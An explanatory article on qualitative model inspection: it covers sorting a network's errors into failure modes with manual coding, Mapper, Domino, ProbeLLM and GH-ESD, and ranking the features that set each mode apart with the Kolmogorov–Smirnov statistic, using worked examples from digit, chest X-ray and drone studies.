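# Qualitative Model Inspection: Using Described Failure Modes to Redesign a Neural Network

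## What qualitative model inspection is

Qualitative model inspection is a way of improving a neural network by studying what kinds of mistakes it makes. An engineer sorts the network's errors into failure modes, which are groups that seem to go wrong in the same way, and looks at examples from each. The engineer then works out which properties set each group apart from inputs that the network handles well, and changes how the network is built or trained. *Fibers of Failure* (Carlsson, Vejdemo-Johansson and colleagues, 2020) defines the practice in similar steps and includes a statistical test to measure how strongly any one feature distinguishes one group from another. The last step is to "go back to the original model design" and consider how to adapt it. The paper calls this use of errors qualitative to contrast it with a quantitative one, in which the engineer leaves the network alone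 and adjusts its outputs by an amount computed from past errors.

### The parts of a model

The practice ends in a change to a network's design, and the first test case from Carlsson and colleagues is small enough to show most of a design's parts. Their network sorts images of handwritten digits, from the public MNIST collection, into ten classes. Its input is 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image. These pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The arrangement of layers and connections is called the architecture. Each layer is made up of units, and a unit's output for a given image is called an activation. Three late layers of 9,216, 128 and 128 units give 9,472 activations per image, and a final layer of ten units turns the activations from the last of these three into a probability for each digit.

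Training gradually adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to lower an objective, a single number that increases as the network's outputs get further from the right answers on the training data (here 60,000 labelled images). Engineers choose the inputs, the training data, the architecture and the objective. These four choices make up the model design, and the connection strengths follow from them. Redesigning a network means changing at least one of the four and retraining if the change requires it.

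An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input so that similar inputs lie close together. The activations of a late layer often serve as an embedding, since two images that the network treats alike tend to produce similar activations even when their pixels differ a good deal. Carlsson and colleagues compared images by their 9,472 activations instead of their raw pixels.

Engineers measure the result by running the network on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that played no part in training. On 10,000 clean test images, the digit network got 99.05% right. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the pixels in each image, accuracy fell to 40.45%. An engineer can tell from this drop that noise does great damage, but very little else. The researchers learned more by inspecting the errors. Among the groups they found were three of noisy fives that the network tended to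 mistake for eights. Specks of noise that happened to close the loops of a written five strongly influenced some of the activations that set these groups apart. An engineer can use this description of the failure to start thinking about design.

### What an average hides

Most published scores are averages over a whole test set, so good results on many easy inputs can hide poor results on a few hard ones. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 street photographs, 950 taken in the daytime and 50 at night. A network correctly labels 931 of the daytime images (98%) and 20 of the night images (40%). Its overall accuracy is 951 out of 1,000, or 95.1%, which looks good. If it failed on every night image, its accuracy would still be 93.1%.

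The night images in this example form a slice, a subset of the data whose members share some property, and because the network does unusually badly on them they form an error slice. *Domino* (2022), a paper on finding such subsets automatically, gives the idea a formal condition. Let ℓ be a measure of performance for which higher is better, such as accuracy, and let S equal 1 for inputs inside the slice and 0 for inputs outside it. Performance on the slice is degraded when

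E[ℓ | S = 1] < E[ℓ | S = 0] − ε

where E stands for the average and ε is the smallest gap that matters for the application. With 40% inside and 98% outside, the condition holds for any ε below 58 percentage points. The choice of ε is a practical judgement, and a hospital will presumably set it lower than a photo-sorting app.

Medical imaging provides a real example with much higher stakes. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist looked through its wrong predictions and noticed that the missed cases were very often patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible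 and scored each group separately, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients who were already being treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

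Reporting scores separately for different groups helps, but only with groups somebody has thought of. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes a simulation in which the researchers planted two artifacts in real medical images and pretended to know about only one. Splitting the scores by the known artifact revealed growing gaps in performance but missed the much larger gaps caused by the other. Searching for groups without using labels for either artifact did find those larger gaps. This is a good part of the reason for starting from the model's errors instead of a checklist of groups.

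### Failure case, failure mode and cause

Three things are easy to run together here. A failure case is one input on which the model's output is wrong or unacceptable. A failure mode is a recurring pattern of failure that a coherent group of failure cases shares. A cause is whatever in the data or the design produces the pattern, so that changing it would make the failures rarer. In the invented example the 30 mislabelled night photographs are failure cases; if most of them turned out to be parked cars labelled as bushes, that would be a failure mode; and nothing in the example so far would explain why it happens. (The slice is wider than the mode, since it also holds the 20 night images that the network got right.)

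In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between the challenge of finding a coherent subset of errors and that of explaining why the model fails on it. They point out that several earlier methods do only the first.

"Fails on dark images" shows how wide the gap can be. It is a good description of a failure mode, and an operator could act on it immediately by not flying a drone at dusk. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) studied this failure in three detectors that search drone photographs for missing people. They artificially darkened the test images to three levels. At the harshest level, equivalent to a dim dusk exposure, all three detectors found nobody on either of two datasets. The researchers then went through the candidate explanations one at a time.

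A detector reports a person only when its confidence passes a threshold, but an overly strict threshold does not explain the collapse, because a score that covers every possible threshold also fell almost to zero. A single bad training run is an unlikely explanation, since two further runs of one of the detectors also ended at zero. The authors rule out architecture because three very different designs all fell to the same level, but that holds only for the harshest darkness. At the mildest level, on one dataset, Faster R-CNN still found 45% of the people while RT-DETR found none in the same images, so architecture does affect how soon the collapse comes. Because Faster R-CNN could still find people in those images, the darkness cannot have simply erased the people from the pixels at that level.

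The remaining possible cause was the training data, which contained no artificially darkened images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained the detectors further on images darkened to the two milder levels. The share of people found at the harshest level, which they kept out of training, rose from zero to between 6% and 19%. The lack of dark examples therefore accounts for part of the failure, but it is hard to say how much. On 300 real night photographs containing 759 people, one detector found 2 people before the extra training and 4 after it. The simulated darkness also combines lower brightness, the grain that cameras produce in poor light and a colour shift towards blue, and they have not yet separated the effects of the three.

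Older work on low light leaves the same ambiguity. Loh and Chan (2018), in *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, found that low-light images made up under 2% of each of three of the best-known public collections, which suggests that the training data is the problem. Yet when they compared the features that networks compute from dark and bright images, they concluded that making a network insensitive to illumination would not be enough to remove the effects of low light. *Low-Light Enhancement Effect on Classification and Detection* (2024) reports that image classifiers lost about 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on dark images, and attributes the loss to a combination of lower brightness, more noise and training on high-quality images. Each of these causes would call for a different change. Adding dark photographs to the training set addresses the gap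 in training, while brightening the inputs addresses the low brightness but may not reduce the noise. If the images no longer contain the information the network needs, no change to the network will help, and the drone needs a thermal camera.

### Two uses of a failure mode, and the order of work

Once engineers have identified a failure mode they can use it in two ways. They can correct the outputs: a correction layer, a set of classifiers placed after the unchanged network, recognises inputs that resemble a known failure mode and adjusts the answer accordingly. This needs no account of why the errors occur, only that they be consistent. Or they can let the failure mode guide a redesign, which does need such an account, or at least a good guess at one, because the engineer has to decide which part of the design to change. Qualitative model inspection is the second of these, though the two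 share their first steps and nothing prevents a team from doing both. In order, the work runs as follows:

1. Group the errors into failure modes.
2. Describe each mode through representative examples and the features that distinguish it.
3. Decide whether to correct the outputs or to redesign the model.
4. For a redesign, find the cause and the part of the design it belongs to.
5. Make the change, and retrain where the change needs it.
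6. Test whether the failure mode has shrunk, and whether anything else has got worse.

### Where the practice comes from

Researchers looked through systems' mistakes for patterns long before the practice had a name. Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014), in *Towards Transparent Systems*, remark in a footnote that researchers often debug their systems this way but cannot do it very systematically or at scale. They proposed automating the search and describing the results in words. Someone first annotates every image with simple yes-or-no attributes (73 for a set of celebrity faces, such as "blonde hair" or "pointy nose", and 85 for a set of animals). The method then clusters the misclassified images and, for each cluster, picks out a few attributes that most of its members share and that correctly classified images mostly lack. The output is a "specification sheet", a list of conditions under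 which the system is likely to fail. One entry for the animal set covers animals that are small and not strong.

Qualitative model inspection was meant to help both engineers and users. An engineer who learned that a face recogniser kept failing on older Asian actresses could collect more photographs of them and retrain it, while a user could take a better-lit picture or ignore the answer. Virginia Tech's *Engineering's Devi Parikh seeks to lessen failures in computerized visual recognition programs* (2014), a news item on one of the paper's three authors, gives the example of a program trained only on pictures of grizzlies beside a lake, which may treat the water as part of the bear and fail to recognise polar bears.

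Their evidence supports the sheets' readability more than their use in redesign. Lay workers who received an attribute list and an image correctly judged whether the image fitted the list 85% of the time for faces and 74% for animals, where guessing would give 50%. The method automatically predicted failures better than the classifier's own confidence did on faces (an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.68 against 0.64) and equally well on animals (0.77 for both). The systems studied were support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, not neural networks. They left using a sheet to build a better system to future work, and acknowledged that a sheet might capture correlations that predict failure without causing it.

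The name came four years later, when *Fibres of Failure* (Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2018), a preprint on the noisy digits, used the heading "Qualitative: model inspection" for a passage that the 2020 journal article repeats almost word for word. Both papers group errors with Mapper, an algorithm that turns a dataset into a graph of overlapping clusters. The preprint closes by treating a failure mode as evidence of both a local bias that one can correct for and a coherent set of failures that may point to a fault in the design. The 2020 paper adds a second case, a network that predicts the electricity use of a steel furnace.

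Neither paper carries out a redesign, the last step in the definition. The preprint states that it does not aim to modify the network, and the 2020 conclusions offer only "guidance" for future models of the furnace. Evidence that redesign helps therefore has to come from elsewhere.

Later research has mostly focused on finding and describing failure modes, often under the name of slice discovery. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) look for whole sentences that describe the visual conditions in which a model underperforms, much as the specification sheets did with lists of attributes. Konforti and colleagues object that such descriptions can be fluent but wrong, because they usually come from a separate language model that has no connection to how the failing network reached its answer. They instead use networks that first predict human-readable concepts ("dark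 skin", "asymmetry") and then derive the answer from those, so they can trace an error to the concept the network got wrong. They then still need to find out why it got that concept wrong.

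## Grouping errors into failure modes

The simplest way to group errors is to read them. An engineer draws a random sample of failure cases, writes a short note on what went wrong in each, groups notes that describe the same problem, and counts the cases in each group. Social scientists call the notes "codes" and have long used this method to analyze interviews and field notes. People who study language models have borrowed both the method and the vocabulary. Reading thousands of errors is slow, and several algorithms now do part of the work. They differ mainly in how they define similarity between errors.

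### Reading and sorting by hand

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the procedure for AI systems that write software. Each failure comes as a trace, a record of every step from the user's request to the final state. The reader goes through each trace from beginning to end, takes open-ended notes, and only then groups them into roughly five to ten themes. It is better to choose the categories after the reading, because an early list in that work left out failure modes that turned out to dominate the project's own traces. A trace often contains several visible faults that follow from one earlier mistake. If a bad plan sent the later work to the wrong module, the reader counts one planning error, because counting every symptom would give long runs too much weight.

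Categories depend on who reads the failures, so many teams use more than one annotator. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), each annotator proposed categories alone, then the group met to merge overlapping categories and clarify vague definitions. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) used a card sort, in which annotators treat each failed trace as a card and group similar cards. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) used two annotators to categorize failures reported by users of open-source language models. They started with a random 20% of the cases, then checked their categories against unseen cases until they found no new ones. They listed 33 kinds of symptom separately from 27 kinds of root cause so that descriptions of failures would not be mistaken for explanations.

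Error counts are more informative when they can be compared across conditions. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions as text and as pictures of the text, then coded 4,195 of the errors. Calculation and formatting errors rose with pictures, while conceptual and reasoning errors stayed about the same. This is consistent with their observation that the models wrote much shorter answers to pictures and skipped the working.

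Language models can also do the coding. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) used five, partly to avoid relying on the researchers' intuitions, though model-generated codes can include duplicates and outliers. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* did not automate the coding because a model may put an unfamiliar failure in a generic category. New kinds of failure are often what the reader is looking for.

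How many errors should someone read? Suppose a failure mode makes up a fraction p of all errors and the engineer reads n errors chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains no case of it at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure mode makes up 2% of errors, a random sample of 100 errors has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing no cases of it. One or two cases may not look like a pattern, and the chance of getting three or more is only about 32%. The engineer would have to read about 150 errors for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and a little over 300 for the same chance of seeing at least three. A mode that makes up 10% of errors will almost certainly appear in a sample of 100, but the count could easily be anywhere from 5 to 15, so small differences between categories mean little.

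Some researchers stop reading when further traces yield no new codes. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of security flaws in code that AI agents had repaired, ended coding once two consecutive batches of 50 traces had produced no new codes. This rule requires reading at least 100 traces. If the traces are in random order, the chance of missing a mode that occurs in 2% of them is at most 13%.

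A sample of errors, however large, cannot show how often the model fails on a given kind of input, so the engineer also needs the cases it got right. If 30% of a network's errors are night photographs, but 30% of all the photographs were taken at night, the network is no worse on night photographs than on the others. Manual inspection is also open to confirmation bias, as *Domino* points out, since people tend to find the patterns they expect.

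### Mapper: a graph of overlapping clusters

Carlsson and colleagues grouped the errors of their digit network with Mapper. The graph it produces is a set of nodes with lines between some of them, and each node is a cluster of similar data points. The 2018 preprint by Carlsson and colleagues gives the steps, which in plain terms are:

1. Choose one or more filter functions. A filter gives every data point a number, such as the size of the model's error on it.
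2. Cut the range of each filter into N equal intervals and widen them so that neighbours overlap. If the filter runs from a to b, and Δ = (b − a)/N, then interval number s runs from a + (s − 1 − p/2)Δ to a + (s + p/2)Δ, where p is the chosen overlap, between 0 and 1.
3. Collect the points that fall in each interval. With several filters, collect the points that fall in each combination of intervals.
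4. Cluster the points within each collection by how similar they are in the full data. The preprint uses single linkage, which joins points that lie closer than some cut-off and so lets a cluster grow through a chain of near neighbours.
5. Draw a node for each cluster, and a line between two nodes whenever their clusters share a point.

For example, the filter could be the probability that the network assigns to the correct digit, which is low when the network is badly wrong. With five intervals and an overlap of 0.5, the intervals are 0 to 0.25, 0.15 to 0.45, 0.35 to 0.65, 0.55 to 0.85 and 0.75 to 1. An image with a probability of 0.20 falls in the first two, so it can link a cluster in one to a cluster in the other. Images at 0.05 and 0.95 cannot share a cluster, however similar they are otherwise.

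Carlsson and colleagues use prediction error as a filter because ordinary clustering might group a misread five with a correctly read five that produces similar activations. That group would describe a kind of image rather than a kind of failure. With the filter, Mapper separates the two before it compares their activations. The clustering step then separates images that have errors of the same size but different activations.

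According to the preprint, this guarantees that any group taken from the graph is homogeneous in its errors. Strictly, the guarantee holds only for a single node. In the example above, the probabilities within one cluster can differ by at most 0.3, the width of an interval. But a failure mode usually spans several linked nodes, and the error could change a lot along a chain of them.

The choice of groups matters, and it can be made by eye or automatically. Someone choosing by eye looks for "flares" (tightly connected branches that stick out from the core of the graph) or for tightly connected pieces with only loose links to the rest, and tries to keep the error within each group nearly constant. The automatic method gives more weight to lines between nodes with similar average errors, builds a tree of possible groupings from those weights, and picks the best division using a measure called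 Louvain modularity. In both papers the researchers used a commercial version of Mapper made by Ayasdi, whose grouping algorithm is patented. A team that uses an open-source version may have to supply its own way of choosing groups.

For the digit study, Carlsson and colleagues mixed the 10,000 clean test images with 10,000 noisy ones and split them into five parts, or folds. They built five graphs, each from a different four of the five parts, so each graph covered 16,000 images. They used four filters:

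- the first principal component, which is the single direction along which the activations vary most
- the probability of the digit that the network predicted
- the probability of the correct digit, which served as the measure of error
- the correct digit itself

The last of these ensures that every group has one correct answer, which a correction layer can later substitute for the network's answer. Before comparing images by their 9,472 activations, the researchers rescaled each activation by its variance. They left out the ten final outputs because the filters already use those probabilities.

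They then kept as failure modes all groups with at least 15 images and an accuracy below 99.05%, the network's score on clean images. Four of the graphs gave 41 failure modes and one gave 37. On average the groups held 4,937 of the 16,000 images. Only about 10 of those were clean, and the rest made up roughly 62% of the noisy images. The accuracy threshold is very lenient, since a group of 100 images with a single mistake would count as a failure mode. The 41 groups are probably best treated as candidates, some of which are much clearer failures than others.

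The furnace study shows more plainly that a group is not necessarily a failure mode. Its filters were the first principal component, the model's error and the true electricity use. The error kept its sign, which separated overestimates from underestimates. Mapper produced 88 groups of 15 or more batches of steel, which covered 82% of the 9,533 batches, too much of the data for every group to be a failure. The researchers chose four large groups to inspect, two with the highest errors and two with the lowest.

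### Mixture models in an embedding space

Mapper cuts the data up by error and then clusters each piece. *Domino*, from 2022, does both at once with an error-aware mixture model. The method starts with an embedding of every input, usually from a model such as CLIP, which learned from images and captions together and places an image near text that describes it. It then assumes that each input belongs to one of several hidden slices. A slice has a typical region of the embedding space (a bell-shaped cloud), typical true labels and typical predictions. Fitting the model means choosing the slices that maximise

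Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here i indexes the inputs and j the slices, Sⱼ denotes membership in slice j, z is the embedding, y is the true label and ŷ is the model's prediction. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each input is to belong to each slice and re-estimating the slices from their likely members, until both converge.

The exponent γ controls how much the errors affect the slices. If γ is zero, the labels and predictions drop out of the formula, and the slices depend only on what the inputs look like. If γ is very large, the labels and predictions dominate, and the slices approach the cells of a confusion matrix, which counts how often the model predicts each class for inputs of each true class. With a value in between, a slice might contain similar-looking chest X-rays that show a collapsed lung but that the model classified as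 healthy.

The Domino paper tested its method on 1,235 problems built from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. Each problem had at least one slice, with known membership, on which the model did badly. Some slices were rare in training, some broke a correlation that the model could have relied on, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found the true slice in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The scoring was somewhat generous because it compared each true slice with the best match among all the slices the method returned, while an engineer who doesn't know the true slice has to look through all of them.

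On photographs where the slice broke a correlation, simply sorting the inputs into the cells of the confusion matrix worked better than the mixture model. This is perhaps not surprising, because with the collapsed-lung detector, the patients without chest drains stood out as soon as someone looked at the missed cases.

The other result is that, for real trained classifiers on photographs, using the classifier's own activations as the embedding did nearly 15 percentage points worse than using embeddings from general-purpose models. The score was the share of a slice's top ten members that truly belonged to it. The gap was much smaller for slices that broke a correlation. A network that depends on drains has to represent them somewhere in its activations, but it may hardly represent a rare subclass it never learned to distinguish. This counts somewhat against measuring similarity only by activations,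 as the digit study did, although the noise there strongly affected the activations and the groups came out reasonably clear.

### Searching for new failures

Both methods can group only the errors that the test set contains. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to write new test questions for a language model and follow up on the ones that the model gets wrong. The search starts from questions in existing benchmarks and has two modes. In the Macro mode, the program uses representative questions from the areas it has already covered to write one on a different topic. In the Micro mode, it changes details of an existing question, such as names or attributes.

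The questions form a tree in which each new one branches off from an earlier one. To decide where to continue, the program gives each branch the score

failure rate + β √(log N(parent) / N(branch))

where N counts how many times the search has already visited a place and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours branches that have produced many failures, and the second favours branches that the search has mostly ignored. The program can run Python code and search the web to build questions and work out reference answers, and GPT-5.2 judges whether the tested model's answer agrees with the reference.

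GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the right one. The program embeds the question and this description together, so two errors are close in the embedding space when both their questions and their descriptions are similar. The HDBSCAN algorithm then clusters the errors by looking for dense regions in that space. It does not need the number of clusters in advance, and it labels isolated points as noise instead of forcing them into a cluster. A language model then describes each cluster from a few central failures and a few at its edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right.

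Huang and colleagues tried this on 12 models from 2024 and 2025 with five benchmarks, allowing 100 search steps per benchmark. Between 31% and 90% of the new questions produced errors, depending on the model and the benchmark. For four of the models they compared the clusters with those from the existing benchmarks:

| Model tested | Clusters, benchmarks | Clusters, ProbeLLM | Average size (rounded), benchmarks | Average size (rounded), ProbeLLM |
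|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 | 114 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 10 | 30 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 19 | 60 | 13 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 18 | 25 | 11 |

For Llama, the clusters from each source hold about 240 failures in total, so the larger number of clusters is not simply due to more errors. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources and clustered them together, few clusters contained both. They take this to mean that the search finds failure modes the benchmarks miss. This is plausible, but the Micro mode writes variations on a single question, which would form small, tight clusters even if the underlying weakness were broad.

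Huang and colleagues also compared ProbeLLM's search with two older methods on Llama 3.1 8B. AutoDetect looks for weaknesses by writing harder questions around topics that the model has failed on. PAIR is designed to break a model's safety training, and they include it only as a reference point. Across the five benchmarks, error rates were 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, 35% to 46% for PAIR and 71% to 90% for ProbeLLM. HDBSCAN labelled 61% of AutoDetect's cases as noise, meaning that they belonged to no failure mode, compared with 77% of PAIR's and 37% of ProbeLLM's. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though, 50.5% of ProbeLLM's cases were noise.

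Five annotators, all computer science students, checked samples of the output. When shown four failures from one cluster and one from another, they identified the odd one out 93% of the time, which is good evidence that the clusters are coherent. They also judged 94% of the reference answers correct. The share of correct reference answers is likely to be lower among the recorded failures, because a model's correct answer is recorded as a failure when the reference answer is wrong.

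### Errors on objects within an image

So far, each output has been either right or wrong as a whole. But a detector that draws boxes around objects can find nine cars in a street photograph and miss a bicycle. If the engineer marks the whole photograph as an error, any method that looks for features common to the errors will pick up the cars, even though the detector found them correctly.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) therefore uses the single object as its unit. A unit may be an object the model detected correctly, an object it missed, a region where it detected an object that was not there, or a region where its outline was wrong. For segmentation, where the model labels individual pixels, the unit is a box around the wrongly labelled region.

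Their method also reverses the usual order and writes the descriptions before forming the groups. A language model lists conditions that are likely to make the task hard, such as "bicycle at night". A second list comes from captions of particular regions in a sample of the images, and covers peculiarities of the dataset that nobody would guess in advance. A vision-language model then looks at each unit and answers whether the description fits it. The method turns the raw scores z that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

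match = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If a description captures a failure mode, objects that match it better should fail more often. Zhang and colleagues keep the units with a match above 0.5, sort them, slide a window along the list and fit a line to match and error within each window. They accept the description if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. They accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. "Cars occluded severely by trees" had too few examples to decide.

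Taking the steepest window seems risky, since a window may hold as few as five units and a long list has many windows where a steep line could appear by chance. The researchers also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which looks safer. Its F1 score, which combines the share of accepted descriptions that are right with the share of true failure modes found, was 0.78, against 0.77 for the slope, and it held up after a correction for testing many descriptions.

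To build the benchmark for this method, three senior researchers went through the pooled errors of four detectors and one segmentation model on about 12,000 images and defined 21 failure modes for each task. Annotators then spent 1,500 person-hours matching errors to these modes. Of the top ten members that GH-ESD returned for each detection failure mode, 73% were correct on average, compared with 63% for HiBug2. HiBug2 is an earlier method that labels objects with tags and searches for tag combinations associated with errors. For the top five, with both methods using the same language model, GH-ESD scored 78% and HiBug2 77%. On segmentation, GH-ESD reached 80.5%, with no other method to compare it with, but it got none right for surfboards lying on land.

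The methods differed more in how much an engineer would have to read. GH-ESD produced 102 descriptions, 74% of which matched a true failure mode, and together they covered 90% of the true failure modes. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, 36% of which matched, and they covered 71%. Tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded" cannot specify that a person is standing in front of the bicycle. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's descriptions and judged the matches, which may have favored GH-ESD slightly.

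Zhang and colleagues tested how much working with single objects contributes by comparing single faces with whole images for one description, "faces partially hidden by objects", and keeping everything else the same. Precision among the top ten was 0.80 with single faces and 0.60 with whole images. This is only one example, but the difference is in the expected direction. The benchmark is also tidier than real data, because its makers replaced every prediction outside the 42 failure modes with the correct answer.

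### How the choices change the groups

Suppose a language model misremembers a constant in one chemistry question, drops a minus sign in another, and drops a minus sign in a question about loans. Grouping the errors by topic puts the chemistry questions together, which might lead an engineer to add chemistry to the training data. Grouping them by how the model failed puts the two dropped minus signs together and suggests a different change. Huang and colleagues define a failure mode by how the model fails, so they embed a description of the error. But they also embed the question, and some of their clusters still look a lot like topics. For example, they highlight a GPT-5.2 cluster about "Hyperfine Splitting in EPR Spectroscopy", from which an engineer can learn where the model fails but little about how. Grouping by how the model failed also depends on another model's description of the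 error, which can be wrong.

Group size is another trade-off. Large groups mix different failures, as the two clusters of 114 that the existing benchmarks gave for Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably do, while small groups are more likely to have a high error rate by chance. Suppose a network is wrong on 10% of inputs, with no pattern, and someone sorts the inputs at random into groups of 15. About 1.3% of the groups will have five or more errors, at least three times the average rate. That is two or three groups out of 200, or about 47 out of 3,666, the number of tag combinations in HiBug2. An engineer can guard against this by checking whether a group still has a high error rate on data that was not used to find it.

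Automatic selection makes it easy to repeat the grouping with other settings and check whether the same failures stay together. Huang and colleagues reran HDBSCAN with minimum cluster sizes from 3 to 15 and several values of a second setting that controls how dense a cluster must be. For every pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination of settings, they measured the share of combinations under which the pair stayed together. The average share ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across four models. Huang and colleagues describe the failure modes as stable, which seems fair for the top of that range, but at 0.55 the average pair stays together under only slightly more than half of the combinations.

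The five graphs in the digit study offer a weaker check. Four had 41 groups and one had 37, but similar counts do not show that the groups were the same. Any two graphs also shared 12,000 of their 16,000 images, which makes agreement between them less informative.

When a program writes the test questions, the choice of program also affects the results. Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on four of the benchmarks with questions from two different generators. Questions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 led to an average error rate of 31% and 6 clusters, while questions from Llama 3.3 70B led to 56% and 11 clusters. Llama's questions led to more clusters partly because there were more errors to cluster. The number of failure modes therefore depends on the search as well as the model, and an engineer comparing two versions of a model by that number has to keep the generator and the settings the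 same.

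## Choosing examples and finding the features that set a mode apart

Once the errors are grouped, the next step is to work out what the members of each group have in common. Usually a person looks at a few examples, and a program ranks the features that differ most between the group and some other set of inputs. The resulting description can easily fit every example the person looked at and still be wrong about where the model fails.

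### Which examples to show

The central examples, the failure cases nearest the middle of the group, are a natural place to start. They show what is typical of the mode but can make it look more uniform than it is. Boundary cases, which only just belong to the group, show how far it extends. If the central cases are all bicycles at night and the boundary cases include bicycles in tunnels, the problem is more likely to be darkness than the time of day.

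Looking only at failures can mislead an engineer. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera et al., 2023) points out that slice discovery algorithms favour errors, so the images they return may badly misrepresent the wider group a viewer has in mind. Suppose a test set has 200 photographs of skis on snow and the model misses the skis in 40 of them. An algorithm that looks for errors could return 20 of those 40. Someone who sees 20 snowy failures will probably conclude that the model fails on snow, although it gets 80% of the snowy photographs right. The remedy is to show the failures next to similar inputs that the model handles correctly, as ProbeLLM does for its boundary cases. The viewer then has to find something that the failures share and the successes lack.

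Researchers have not settled on how many examples to use. Johnson and colleagues note that researchers often describe their own slices from the top 3, 5 or 10 images. They limited their own experiment to 20 images per slice because more might overload people, but several participants still asked to see others.

### What the group is compared with

A feature is distinctive only in comparison with something else. In the invented street photographs from earlier, the network mislabelled 30 of the 50 night images. Suppose parked cars appear in 24 of those 30, in 2 of the 20 night images it labelled correctly, and in 200 of the 950 daytime images.

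| Feature | The 30 night failures | All 970 other images | The 20 night images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at night | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Shows a parked car | 80% | 21% | 10% |

Darkness is by far the most distinctive feature when the failure mode's images are compared with all the other images. When they are compared with only the correctly labelled night images, darkness makes no difference and parked cars stand out instead. The first comparison helps an operator decide when to distrust the network, while the second helps an engineer see what goes wrong in the dark. It would be a mistake to conclude from the first comparison alone that the network needs more night photographs of every kind.

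Carlsson and colleagues used both kinds of comparison. In the furnace study, they compared each group with all the remaining batches of steel. In the digit study, they compared groups of misread fives with a group of fives that the network read correctly, which excludes the features that all fives share.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

When there are hundreds of features, the engineer needs a number to rank them by. Carlsson and colleagues use the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. For any value x, let F₁(x) be the share of the first group whose feature is at or below x, and F₂(x) the same share for the second group. These two curves are the groups' cumulative distributions, and the statistic is the largest vertical gap between them:

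D = maxₓ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

If 80% of the failures have a brightness of 30 or less, compared with 25% of the correct cases, and no other cut-off gives a wider gap, D is 0.55. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For a yes-or-no feature, D is the difference between the shares of the two groups that have it. In the street photographs, D for darkness is 0.98 when the failures are compared with all the other images and 0 when they are compared with the correctly labelled night images.

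Two random samples from the same population will also show some gap. The test rejects the idea that both groups come from one distribution when

D > c(α) √((n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂))

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, α is the significance level and c(α) is a constant, about 1.63 at the 1% level. The furnace study had 9,533 batches. If a group holds 100 of them, there are 9,433 others, the square root comes to about 0.1005, and the threshold is about 0.164. It depends mostly on the smaller group. For a group of 15, the smallest that Carlsson and colleagues kept, it would be about 0.42, and for a group of 1,000 only about 0.05. A difference too small to matter can therefore be significant in a large group, which is a good reason to rank features by D and not by significance. A closely matched comparison group also has a cost, because it is usually small. With 30 night failures and 20 night successes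 the threshold is roughly 0.47, although the difference of 0.70 for parked cars still clears it.

The statistic measures only the widest gap between the two distributions, so it does not show which group has the higher values, or whether the difference lies in the middle of the range or at one end. Carlsson and colleagues acknowledge this and also plot the two distributions.

Statistical software usually reports D with a p-value, the probability of getting a gap at least as large as the observed one if both groups came from the same distribution. The 2020 paper instead describes it as the probability that the two samples come from the same distribution, a common and sometimes serious mistake. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 features, of which only 10 really differ between the groups. About 10 of the other 990 will have p-values below 0.01 by chance. Even if all 10 real differences also fall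 below that level, about half of the features that do so will not really differ between the groups.

### When the groups were formed from the same features

A more serious problem with p-values here is that the test assumes the groups were chosen without looking at the feature. Clustering puts similar values together, so the groups will differ on the features that formed them even when the data contain only one kind of thing.

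In an extreme case, someone splits 200 numbers from a single bell-shaped distribution at the median into a low group and a high group. The groups do not overlap, so D is 1, far above the 1% threshold of 0.23, and the p-value is practically zero, even though all the numbers came from one population. Fresh data will not help if the same rule sorts them, because another 200 numbers split at the same point will also form two groups that do not overlap.

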